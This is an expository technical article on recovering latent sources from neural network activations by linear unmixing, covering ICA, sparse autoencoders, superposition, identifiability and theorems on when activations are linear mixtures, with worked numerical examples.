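# Recovering latent sources from neural network activations by linear unmixing

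## Sources, mixtures and neural activations

Linear unmixing is the task of recovering unknown quantities from their weighted sums when the weights are also unknown. Signal engineers call the general problem blind source separation. Neural network researchers now use the same mathematics to look for concepts in the numbers a network computes.

The textbook case, which Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, use to introduce the subject, is a cocktail party. Several people talk at once while several microphones record the room. Each microphone picks up a sum of all the voices, in proportions that depend on its distance from each speaker. With two speakers and two microphones, the recordings at any instant are

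x₁ = a₁₁s₁ + a₁₂s₂
x₂ = a₂₁s₁ + a₂₂s₂

or, in matrix form, x = As. The voices s₁ and s₂ are the sources and A is the mixing matrix, terms that Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, also uses. If the four weights in A were known, this would be two equations in two unknowns. The separation is "blind" because the weights are as hidden as the voices. All that the listener has is a long recording, in which A stays the same from instant to instant, and some general expectation of how voices behave.

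The word "unmixing" is standard in hyperspectral imaging, where a sensor records the light from each patch of ground in many narrow wavelength bands. A satellite pixel covers around 30 metres on the ground, according to *Benchmarking Hyperspectral Foundation Models for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2026), so it probably includes more than one material. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) gives the example of a pixel that is 30% grass and 70% road, whose spectrum is 0.3 times the spectrum of grass plus 0.7 times that of road surface. Blind unmixing estimates the pure spectra and the proportions together. In *A convex model for non-negative matrix factorization and dimensionality reduction* (2011), Esser, Möller and colleagues write this problem and blind source separation with the same equation, and they call spectral unmixing ill-posed. A problem is ill-posed if it has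 no solution, has several, or has one that jumps when the data change slightly. For satellite images, physics limits the possible solutions, since a pixel cannot contain a negative amount of grass. Fewer such limits are available for neural networks, because nobody knows beforehand what the sources are or how many there are.

### The linear model of an activation

A neural network passes its input, a sentence for example, through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. An activation is the vector x of d numbers that one chosen layer produces for one input. For simplicity, take each number to be the output of one neuron. The linear model treats the activation as a mixture of n sources:

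x = As = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Here sᵢ is the value of source i for this input, and aᵢ, the i-th column of A, is the direction in which that source contributes to the activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of what a source might stand for. The equation is a hypothesis about the network, whereas at the cocktail party it follows from how sound waves add.

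Vocabulary differs between fields. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists "sources", "factors of variation", "latent variables", "features" and "concepts" as names for much the same thing. Work on sparse methods usually calls the mixing matrix a dictionary. An activation's code is the vector of source values that a method assigns to it. The support is the set of sources that are non-zero for a given input, and k is the size of that set. In a network with thousands of sources, k might be a few dozen.

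A layer with two neurons and two sources can illustrate mixing. Source 1 is "written in French", with direction a₁ = (0.8, 0.6), and source 2 is "mentions a dog", with direction a₂ = (−0.6, 0.8).

| Input | s₁ (French) | s₂ (dog) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| English, with a dog | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| French, with a dog | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

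Neuron 2 responds to both French and dogs. The inputs that activate it most are French sentences about dogs, followed by a mix of other French sentences and other sentences about dogs. Neuron 1 is just as hard to interpret, because the two sources push it in opposite directions and nearly cancel when both are present. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Both sources can still be recovered exactly, since 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ equals s₁ and −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ equals s₂. The two source directions are at right angles to each other but are not aligned with the neurons. Shi and colleagues illustrate this by rotating a tidy two-neuron code by 45 degrees.

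Neurons without a simple interpretation are common. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. This result is consistent with most neurons mixing several concepts, but it would also be expected if many neurons had no short description at all.

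### Fewer, as many or more sources than dimensions

The difficulty of unmixing depends first on how n compares with d. We assume for now that A is known and that its columns point in different directions.

When there are fewer sources (n) than dimensions, the activations lie in an n-dimensional subspace, and a fixed linear map, the pseudoinverse of A, recovers the sources. This would be the case for a layer of 10,000 neurons that represented ten concepts. When there are exactly as many sources as dimensions, A is square and s = A⁻¹x, as in the example of French and dogs. Classical independent component analysis works in this setting. In both cases, the only difficulty is finding A.

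With more sources than dimensions, the model is overcomplete, and knowing A is no longer enough to recover the sources. Some non-zero vectors v satisfy Av = 0, and adding any of them to the code leaves the activation unchanged. Infinitely many codes therefore fit each activation, and no linear map can undo the mixing for all of them. A network that stores its concepts this way is in superposition. It uses more source directions than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. Definitions of superposition vary somewhat. Klindt and colleagues and Shi and colleagues base theirs on overlapping directions, which can also occur when n is no larger than d, and the survey also requires that a decoder be able to read the sources back. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* uses the term only when n is greater than d, the case in which matrix inversion fails.

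In superposition, every overlap between two directions causes interference, so a readout of one source picks up some of the other. Superposition is workable because high-dimensional spaces have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions and because sources are assumed to be sparse. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap (absolute inner product) among n unit-length directions in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is only 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Sparsity means that few sources are active on any one input, so the small overlaps rarely add up to a large error.

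Shi and colleagues give an example with three unit-length directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and sources that take only non-negative values. If source 1 alone is active with value t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Applying ReLU, a common neural network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves t, 0 and 0, which are the correct source values. Two dimensions can therefore represent three sources without loss when only one is active. But if all three are active with equal values, their directions sum to zero and the activation is the same as for an input with no active source, so no method could tell the two inputs apart.

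The survey also encodes two sources in a single dimension as x = s₁ − s₂, where each source is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Reading s₁ as the positive part of x and s₂ as the negative part fails only when both sources are active. This readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each source's variance, which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as the sources become rarer. The best linear readout explains 50% at every p. A poor score from a linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a source is missing from the activations.

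### What counts as recovering the sources

Some details of A and s are beyond recovery in every version of the problem. Doubling the column a₁ and halving s₁ leaves x as it was. So does flipping the sign of both, or calling source 1 source 2 and swapping the columns to match. In the notation of Forré, with the constant offset left out, any reordering matrix P and any invertible diagonal matrix Λ satisfy

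As = (APΛ)(Λ⁻¹P⁻¹s)

so the sources are at best recoverable up to order, sign and scale. Practitioners settle the scale by convention, for example by giving every source a variance of one or every column a length of one. Little is lost, since "written in French" is the same concept whether it comes first or fortieth in the list.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. Their counterexample is a program that simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so more tosses would not reveal μ. Identifiability is a property of the model and its assumptions,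 so a better algorithm cannot supply it. For unmixing, researchers relax the definition and call the sources identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them except for order, sign and scale. The equation x = As alone does not meet even this weaker definition, because multiplying A by an invertible matrix and s by its inverse leaves x unchanged. Every method therefore adds an assumption.

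To measure how close an attempt has come, researchers generate data from sources that they know and compare these with the recovered ones. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. Write r(j, i) for the correlation, over many inputs, between true source j and recovered source i. In the form that *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) gives,

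MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σⱼ |r(j, π(j))|

where π runs over all one-to-one matchings of true to recovered sources. The maximum takes care of order, the absolute value of sign, and the correlation itself of scale.

On four inputs, the true sources might be s₁ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and s₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1), and a method might return u₁ = (−2, −2, 2, 2) and u₂ = (1.75, −0.25, 0.25, −1.75). The first output, u₁, equals −2s₂, so it recovers source 2 perfectly except for its sign and scale. The second, u₂, equals s₁ + 0.75s₂, so it still mixes source 1 with a good deal of source 2.

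| Correlation | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0 | 0.8 |
| s₂ | −1 | 0.6 |

Matching in the order given yields (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. The other matching yields (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.9, which is larger and is therefore the MCC. It is below 1 only because of the leak in u₂.

The MCC can be high even when the recovered sources are still mixtures. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that the score can reach 0.97 in this case if the true sources are strongly correlated, because each mixture then resembles every source. Computing the MCC also requires knowing the true sources, which are not known for a trained language model. Researchers can therefore use it to test a method on simulated data, but not to verify what the method finds in a real network.

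Three families of methods recur in this work. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for an unmixing whose outputs are statistically independent and non-Gaussian. Dictionary learning estimates the mixing matrix and the codes together, requiring each code to have few non-zero entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that computes a sparse code from an activation in one step, then rebuilds the activation from that code with a linear decoder.

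### History

Researchers first applied ICA to learned representations of single words, long before large language models existed. Honkela and colleagues applied it to counts of how often words occur near each other. Their components matched traditional linguistic categories, whereas people could not easily interpret the directions from singular value decomposition, a standard technique that ranks directions by variance.

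In the 2010s, researchers turned to non-negative and sparse codes. Klindt and colleagues review this work, much of which relied on the word intrusion task, in which a person tries to spot the outsider among words that score highest on one dimension. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2012 that precision rose from 46% with singular value decomposition to 92% with non-negative sparse codes. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues sparsified existing word vectors and raised accuracy from 57% to 71%. *SPINE* (2017) used an autoencoder to sparsify them, before the method became well known. Word intrusion scores measure how readable a dimension is, not whether it matches a source that the representation contains.

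In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proposed a theory of how the mixture arises. Under their model of how text is generated, the vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word, weighted by how often each sense occurs. Because a single vector can be split into such a sum in infinitely many ways, they fit all words at once with a shared dictionary of about 2,000 directions, so that the clothing sense of "tie" had to share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket".

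In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) moved from fixed word vectors to the activations of a language model. They learned one overcomplete, non-negative dictionary for all layers of a 12-layer BERT, a language model from 2018. One of its directions represented "left" in the sense of departing. At layer 4, the value of that source alone distinguished the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This result covers only one hand-picked word, but few earlier results had checked a recovered source against human annotation so directly.

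Sparse autoencoders became the main method from 2023, when Bricken and colleagues applied them to a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Templeton and colleagues applied them to a large language model the following year. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) still used ICA, running it on the activations of Llama 3 70B, and found, among other components, one for grammar. By 2025, Klindt and colleagues were asking which algorithms could handle tens of millions of sparse codes.

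## Establishing that activations are a linear mixture

All these methods assume that x = As holds inside the network. The architecture alone does not guarantee this, because many nonlinear operations lie between the input and the chosen layer, and an activation could in principle depend on the sources in almost any way. The case for linearity rests on direct tests of activations and on theorems about optimally trained networks.

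### An additivity test

If x = As, the activation for an input that contains two concepts is the sum of the activations for each concept alone. Klindt and colleagues tested this on images. They used GPT-4 to generate pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of an elephant with a pink ball, and passed all three through ViT-B/16, an image recognition network. They then added the representations of the two single objects and compared the sum with the representation of the combined picture, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The sum approximated the combined representation, and photographs of a dog, a cat and both together gave a similar result. Over ten further examples, the similarity was significantly above a baseline for the network's representations (p < 10⁻⁵) but not for raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88), because adding the pixels of two pictures gives a blurred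 double exposure rather than a scene with two objects.

If additivity held everywhere, it would establish the linear model. Let h(s) be the activation that the sources s produce, and suppose that h(s + s′) = h(s) + h(s′) for all s and s′. Setting s′ = s gives h(2s) = 2h(s), and similar steps give h(qs) = qh(s) for every fraction q. If h is continuous, this extends to all real q. Then h is linear, so h(s) = As for some matrix A.

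The experiment is much weaker than that, because it uses only ten examples and the baseline is easy to beat. Klindt and colleagues describe the baseline as the cosine similarity of the two single-object representations. If these have equal length and are at right angles, the baseline is 0. A network that did not respond to the ball would then represent the combined picture exactly as it represents the elephant. That vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the sum, so the network would beat the baseline without adding anything. Cosine similarity also does not depend on length, so the test cannot distinguish a sum from an average.

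Additivity also cannot hold for every choice of sources. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a scene with a blue triangle and a red square. If the sources are two colours and two shapes, their sum is the same for this scene as for one with a red triangle and a blue square. A network that distinguishes the two scenes must either have further sources, such as "blue triangle", or combine its sources non-additively. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

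### Linear identifiability of classifiers

The main argument for linearity is theoretical. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, base the linear model on proofs that networks trained to classify recover their sources up to a linear mixture. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) give one such proof in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. Roeder and colleagues had proved in 2020 that the representations of different classifiers are linear functions of one another, but they did not connect these representations to the sources behind the data.

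Suppose that the sources s produce an input, such as an image, through a process that may be nonlinear but loses no information. A network turns the input into an activation x. Its last step is a linear readout, which gives each class y the score w(y)·x, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

q(y) = exp(w(y)·x) / Σ exp(w(y′)·x)

where the sum runs over all classes y′. The crucial assumption is that the true class probabilities have the same form in terms of the sources:

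p(y | s) = exp(b(y)·s) / Σ exp(b(y′)·s)

with a fixed vector b(y) for each class. In the model of Reizinger and colleagues, this follows from geometry. The sources lie on a sphere, and those of class y cluster around a centre v(y) with a density proportional to exp(κ v(y)·s), where κ sets how tight the clusters are. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the formula above with b(y) = κ v(y).

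Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. This loss equals a constant plus the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p and q, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero only if they agree. If the layer has enough dimensions, agreement is possible, since the network could undo the generating process and output a suitable linear function of s. At a global minimum, q therefore equals p for almost every input. Now take any two classes, divide the probability of one by that of the other, and take the logarithm. The sums in the denominators cancel, which leaves

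(w(y) − w(y′))·x = (b(y) − b(y′))·s

Each pair of classes gives one such equation, linear in x on the left and linear in s on the right. If d of the differences w(y) − w(y′) are linearly independent, the equations determine x, and the solution has the form x = As.

One example has two sources, two neurons and three classes, with b(1) = (1, 0), b(2) = (0, 1) and b(3) = (0, 0). The log-ratios of classes 1 and 2 against class 3 are then s₁ and s₂. If training ends with the readouts w(1) = (1, 1), w(2) = (1, −1) and w(3) = (0, 0), then x₁ + x₂ = s₁ and x₁ − x₂ = s₂, so x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/2 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/2. The readouts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) would give the same class probabilities with x = s. Both solutions have the same loss, so the argument shows that the activation is a linear mixture of the sources but doesn't determine which mixture.

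Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a more general version. Let B be the matrix with rows b(y), shifted so that the rows average to zero, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged. Its rank n′ is the effective dimension, the number of independent combinations of the sources on which the labels depend. By their Theorem 4.1, if d ≥ n′, every global minimum of the loss satisfies

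x = As + ν(s), with WA = B

where W is the matrix of readouts, A has rank n′, and Wν(s) = 0. The term ν(s) is a part of the activation that the readout ignores. It has no effect on the loss, so it may be nonlinear or arbitrary, and a method that unmixes the whole activation has to deal with it too. The linear part need not carry any information about the sources that the labels do not depend on.

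This version also allows for superposition. Klindt and colleagues point out that the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues requires as many sources as dimensions. In Zhou and Klindt's version, the labels may depend on n sources through only n′ combinations, so a layer with n′ ≤ d < n can still hold a linear mixture of all n. Zhou and Klindt also give conditions under which sparse sources can be recovered from such a mixture, and others under which each neuron encodes a single source.

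Reizinger and colleagues tested how well a linear map could recover the true sources from a trained classifier's activations. In simulations that satisfied their assumptions, the map explained 99.8% of the variance with 5 dimensions, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20. With 5 dimensions and much tighter clusters (κ = 50 instead of 10), the figure fell to 65.5%. The theorem holds for all these settings, so the losses presumably come from finite data and imperfect optimisation. When the cluster distribution broke the assumptions, the map still explained 99.6% of the variance for a Gaussian distribution, but only 85.4% for a Laplace distribution.

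They also trained networks to classify rendered or photographed objects and then tried to read out other properties linearly. In one data set, the correlation between true and predicted object size was 0.21 from raw pixels and 0.99 from the activations of a convolutional network. The lowest correlation for such a network was 0.71, for vertical position in photographs of real objects. They left out periodic properties such as orientation, which a network may represent on a curved surface. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, linear readouts predicted most human-annotated properties better than chance. A few of these properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark, could also be read out from the pixels or from an untrained network.

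Such readouts test a weaker claim than x = As. If a two-neuron layer had the activation (s, s²), a linear readout would recover s perfectly, but the activation would not be linear in s. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the hypothesis that a layer represents features linearly from the hypothesis that later computations can access them linearly.

### Layers with too few dimensions

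Zhou and Klindt's Theorem 4.2 shows that the global minimum is generically nonlinear when d < n′ and the sources fill a region of their space, with a continuous and positive density inside it. As a technical condition, the region must also contain sources that the candidate matrix A maps to zero. "Generically" excludes special cases, such as two classes with identical vectors b(y).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that x = As is optimal. Since d < n′, the sources can move along some line on which As stays at zero, so the network gives every class the same probability all along it. The true class probabilities keep changing. At an optimum, no small change to the activation at any point can reduce the loss, and this requires

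Σ p(y | s) w(y) = w̄

everywhere on the line, where w̄ is the average of the readout vectors. Up to a common factor, each p(y | s) is an exponential function of the position on the line, with a different rate for each class. Exponentials with different rates are linearly independent, so the condition can hold only if all the readout vectors are equal. But then the network would give equal probabilities for every input, and even a slight linear dependence on the sources would achieve a lower loss. So x = As was not optimal after all.

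To check the threshold, Zhou and Klindt set n = n′ = 8, used 64 classes and varied the width of the layer. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear network that had three hidden layers of 128 units, using ten random seeds and three source distributions (exponential, Gaussian and uniform on a sphere).

| Layer width d | Result under all three distributions |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | The nonlinear encoder reaches a lower KL divergence |
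| 8, 10 | Both encoders come close to zero |

The encoders in this sweep apparently received the sources directly, so the sweep confirms the width at which a linear map becomes good enough, but doesn't show that a network can learn to undo a nonlinear generating process. Another of their experiments did include such a process, and with five sources and five neurons, the learned activations were almost perfectly linear in the sources.

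It is unclear which side of the threshold language models fall on. Their classes are tokens (words or pieces of words), and a vocabulary usually contains many more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so n′ could exceed d. Even if it did, Theorem 4.2 would not settle the matter for strictly sparse sources, because vectors with at most k non-zero entries, for k < n, lie on a collection of lower-dimensional subspaces and do not fill any region.

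### Log-probabilities of concepts as sources

For language models, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, propose a different kind of source. In their model, a set of discrete concepts z = (z₁, …, z_ℓ), such as tense or sentiment, gives rise both to a text c and to the token y that follows it. Once the concepts are fixed, c and y are independent. According to their Theorem 2.2, a model trained to predict the next token has activations of the form

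x ≈ A [log p(zᵢ | c)] + b

where the bracket stands for one long vector with an entry for every value of every concept, and b is a constant. The sources are then the log-probabilities of the concept values given the text. A source is 0 if its value is certain and strongly negative if the text nearly rules the value out. Liu and colleagues build their unmixing method on this result.

The derivation again compares two expressions for the same probability. For any setting z of all the concepts, the rules of probability give

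p(y | c) = p(z | c) p(y | z) / p(z | y, c)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the settings z with weights p(z | y) gives

log p(y | c) = Σ p(z | y) log p(z | c) + β(y) − R(y, c)

Here β(y) is the average of log p(y | z), which depends only on the token, and R(y, c) is the average of log p(z | y, c). The network computes log p(y | c) as w(y)·x minus a term that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the equation for a reference token y₀ removes that term:

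(w(y) − w(y₀))·x = Σ [p(z | y) − p(z | y₀)] log p(z | c) + β(y) − β(y₀) − [R(y, c) − R(y₀, c)]

This is exact if the model predicts perfectly. Liu and colleagues derive the theorem by solving for x, replacing the log-probability of each whole setting with the sum of the log-probabilities of its separate concept values, and dropping the bracket containing R.

Each step needs a condition. Solving for x requires diversity, meaning that some d + 1 tokens have d linearly independent difference vectors w(y) − w(y₀). Liu and colleagues found that this nearly holds in Pythia, a family of open language models. Splitting the log-probabilities requires informational sufficiency, meaning that the text almost determines the concepts, so their conditional entropy H(z | c), which measures the remaining uncertainty, goes to zero. Dropping R requires regularity, which limits how much the concept distributions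 p(z | y) may differ between tokens. Their total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) must shrink faster than 1/|log(1 − e^(−H))| as the entropy H goes to zero.

### The approximation at low entropy

The entropy condition is in tension with the conclusion. As a text becomes unambiguous, the probability of each wrong concept value goes to zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity, but there is no reason to expect the activation to diverge too.

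Suppose the only concept is whether a text is French or English. The token "la" has a probability of 3% in French and 0.03% in English, and these probabilities are reversed for "the". Let ε be the probability that the text is English.

| ε | Log-odds of French against English | Log-odds of "la" against "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.11 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 3.91 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 4.51 |
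| 0.000001 | 13.82 | 4.61 |

The last column equals a fixed linear function of the activation plus a constant. In the last step, the log-odds of French double while those of the token rise by only 0.1, so no single linear relation fits. Once a text is almost certainly French, more evidence that it is French barely changes the prediction.

In the exact equation, R accounts for the difference because it contains log p(English | "la", c), which also diverges and cancels the divergence in the term with log p(z | c). Dropping R is harmless only under the regularity condition, but the lemma that Liu and colleagues then use to discard R also shows that the term with log p(z | c) goes to zero. With readouts of fixed size, the activation would then approach a constant and carry no information about the concepts. Moreover, for a given language, p(z | y) does not change when a particular text becomes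 clearer. If the two languages are equally common in the example, the distance between the concept distributions for "la" and "the" is 0.98, however small ε is.

Splitting a joint log-probability into a sum of separate ones causes a similar problem. Suppose two binary concepts always change together, and each takes its unlikely value with probability 0.001. The log-probability that both do is −6.9, but the separate log-probabilities sum to −13.8, and the gap grows as the event becomes rarer. Liu and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the true distribution and the product of its parts goes to zero, but that divergence gives little weight to rare settings, whose logarithms are largest in magnitude.

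In the example, the log-odds of the tokens closely follow those of the languages between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, so the approximation can still be good when a concept is uncertain and some tokens depend strongly on it. This is nearly the opposite of the entropy condition. When the concepts are certain, the activation depends only on their values. It is then a linear mixture of on–off indicators for those values if each concept contributes separately to the log-probability of every token, much as the classifier theorems assume.

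Liu and colleagues also estimated how certain the concepts are in practice. For 27 concepts, such as singular versus plural, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads one property from the activation) and calculated the entropy of its predictions. The entropy was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters, and mostly below 0.15 bits in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. For a concept with two values, 0.15 bits means the less likely value has a probability of about 2%, where the curve in the example has already begun to flatten. The theorem also concerns the joint entropy of all concepts, and small uncertainties about thousands of concepts could add up to a large one. In simulated data with five binary concepts, a linear probe on ten-dimensional activations was 92.3% accurate. This supports linear separability, but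 many activations that are not linear in the log-probabilities would give the same accuracy.

### Middle layers and curved features

All of these theorems assume that training reaches a global optimum, which it may not, and that a linear readout directly follows the activation. They therefore apply to the last layer before the prediction, which is where Liu and colleagues took their activations. Researchers often unmix middle layers, where more nonlinear layers separate the activation from the output, so matching the output probabilities no longer forces the activation to be a linear mixture.

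The evidence for middle layers is mainly empirical. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which linear probes found directions for sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and in which moving the activation along such a direction changed the model's behaviour. The interventions are stronger evidence than the probes, since a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. The paper also offers a reason to expect linearity. Networks consist largely of linear maps with offsets, which can manipulate features that lie along straight directions with little distortion. But the paper describes the strong hypothesis, that all features are separate and universal linear directions, as almost certainly false for transformer language models. The successful results concern individual directions, so they don't establish that the whole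 activation is a weighted sum of sources.

Some features are curved. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a language model represents the number of characters so far. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the activations for successive counts lie along a rippling curve in a subspace of several dimensions. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a similar finding for a surface. In six of seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, a linear decoder could recover the position of objects in the sky from the main directions of variation, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports substantial curvature even where a feature, such as the mean of the model's predicted distribution, is decodable locally, but it has shown this only for numerical tasks.

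Curvature does not by itself contradict x = As. If the activation moves around a circle with angle θ, then

x = a₁ cos θ + a₂ sin θ

which is a linear mixture of the sources cos θ and sin θ, though not of θ. The difficulty lies in what these sources are like. Their squares always sum to 1, so they are not independent, and they are rarely zero, so they are not sparse. A method that assumes independence or sparsity may break the circle into pieces. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* treats separate features and curves as two descriptions that are sometimes equivalent, but notes that the features divide one quantity into many small parts, which makes the model's computation harder to follow.

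### Whether true sources exist

With enough sources, the linear model x = As fits any finite set of activations. Each activation can have its own source, which is 1 for that input and 0 for all others, with the activation itself as the corresponding column of A. The equation then holds exactly but doesn't explain the activations. The model is a testable hypothesis only if it limits the number of sources, limits how many are active at once, or constrains A.

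Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, impose such limits and predict that, if a fixed set of sparse sources exists, small sparse autoencoders should find the most common ones and larger autoencoders should find them again. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had counterparts in every larger autoencoder. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a method that finds directions of high variance. These results are hard to explain if the features are accidents of a single training run. They could still reflect biases that all sparse autoencoders share, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge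 that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that the sources exist.

The theorems about classifiers assume that latent sources produced the input. Klindt and colleagues call the idea of a true generating process "somewhat controversial" and compare it to belief in a Platonic reality. Zhou and Klindt regard this assumption as the largest gap in their theory, and say that whether it holds may be a philosophical question that no data could settle. Klindt and colleagues suggest instead defining the sources as features that some function extracts from the input, without supposing that they produced it. The log-ratio argument still works if the class probabilities depend on those features in the required way, but it works equally well for any invertible mixture of them.

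## Why the data alone do not fix the sources

Even if every activation is exactly a linear mixture, x = As, and a researcher can record any number of activations, the recordings do not determine A or s. Unmixing is therefore ill-posed in Jacques Hadamard's 1902 sense, defined earlier, because the solution is not unique. Some common ways of choosing a solution also violate his condition that it change continuously with the data.

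Hadamard's remaining condition, that a solution exists, causes little trouble, because a linear model with at least as many sources as dimensions can fit any activations. With fewer sources than dimensions, real activations rarely lie exactly in an n-dimensional subspace, so researchers choose the A and s that minimize reconstruction error. Liu and colleagues call the recovery of concept log-probabilities an ill-posed inverse problem and point out that the ambiguity gets worse when sources outnumber dimensions. The extra unknowns enlarge the set of solutions and make it easier to fit noise.

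### Reordering and remixing

As noted earlier, an invertible n × n matrix M can change both A and s without changing the activation:

x = As = (AM)(M⁻¹s)

The change is harmless if M has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column, because it affects only the sources' order, sign and scale. Every other M mixes the sources. Of the n² free numbers in M, n set the scales and the other n² − n mix the sources. With 1,000 sources, the fit leaves 999,000 of these mixing numbers unconstrained.

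The earlier example of French and dogs, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), shows what a harmful M does. If M keeps the first column and replaces the second with the sum of both, the new columns are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.4), and the new sources are s₁ − s₂ and s₂.

| Input | Activation | Original code | Alternative code |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
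| English, with a dog | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| French, with a dog | (0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both codes reproduce all three activations. In the alternative, the first column is still the true direction for French, but its source is now "French minus dog". The second source still has the correct value for "mentions a dog", but its column is the direction of a French text with a dog. Getting a direction right therefore does not guarantee the right source, or the reverse. Someone who added the second column to an activation to add a mention of a dog would also add French.

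Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to language model activations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They conclude that a code can count as the recovered sources only if some further principle selects one of the many solutions that fit the data.

### Whitening leaves a rotation

A mild assumption removes about half of the freedom. Take the square case, n = d, and assume that the sources are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. The covariance matrix of the activations, which researchers can estimate from data, is then

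C = AAᵀ

Whitening multiplies each activation by C^(−1/2), which makes its entries uncorrelated with variance one. The whitened activation equals Us, where U = C^(−1/2)A, and

UUᵀ = C^(−1/2) AAᵀ C^(−1/2) = I

So U is orthogonal, meaning it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Whitening has removed all stretching and shearing from the unknown mixture, and only the rotation is left to find. The covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, whereas A has d² unknowns. The difference, d(d − 1)/2, is the number of free rotation angles, which is 1 for two neurons and 499,500 for 1,000 neurons.

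Consider two neurons with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₂. Their variances are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. Rotating the sources by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2
u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

which are also uncorrelated with variance one. In terms of these, the same activations are x₁ = √2·u₁ and x₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2. The two descriptions disagree about the neurons. In the original, neuron 2 responds to a single source and neuron 1 to a mixture. After the rotation, neuron 1 responds to a single source and neuron 2 to a mixture. The covariance matrix is the same either way and cannot settle which is right.

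Other statistics of the data might settle it, but not if the sources are Gaussian. As Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, independent Gaussian sources with variance one have the joint density

p(s) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2)

If two sources are independent Gaussians with zero mean and equal variance, their joint density depends only on the length of the source vector s, which a rotation does not change. The rotated sources u₁ and u₂ are therefore independent Gaussians too. The distribution of activations is the same for every rotation, so more data would not help identify the original sources. Non-Gaussian sources lack this symmetry, which allows independent component analysis to find the rotation.

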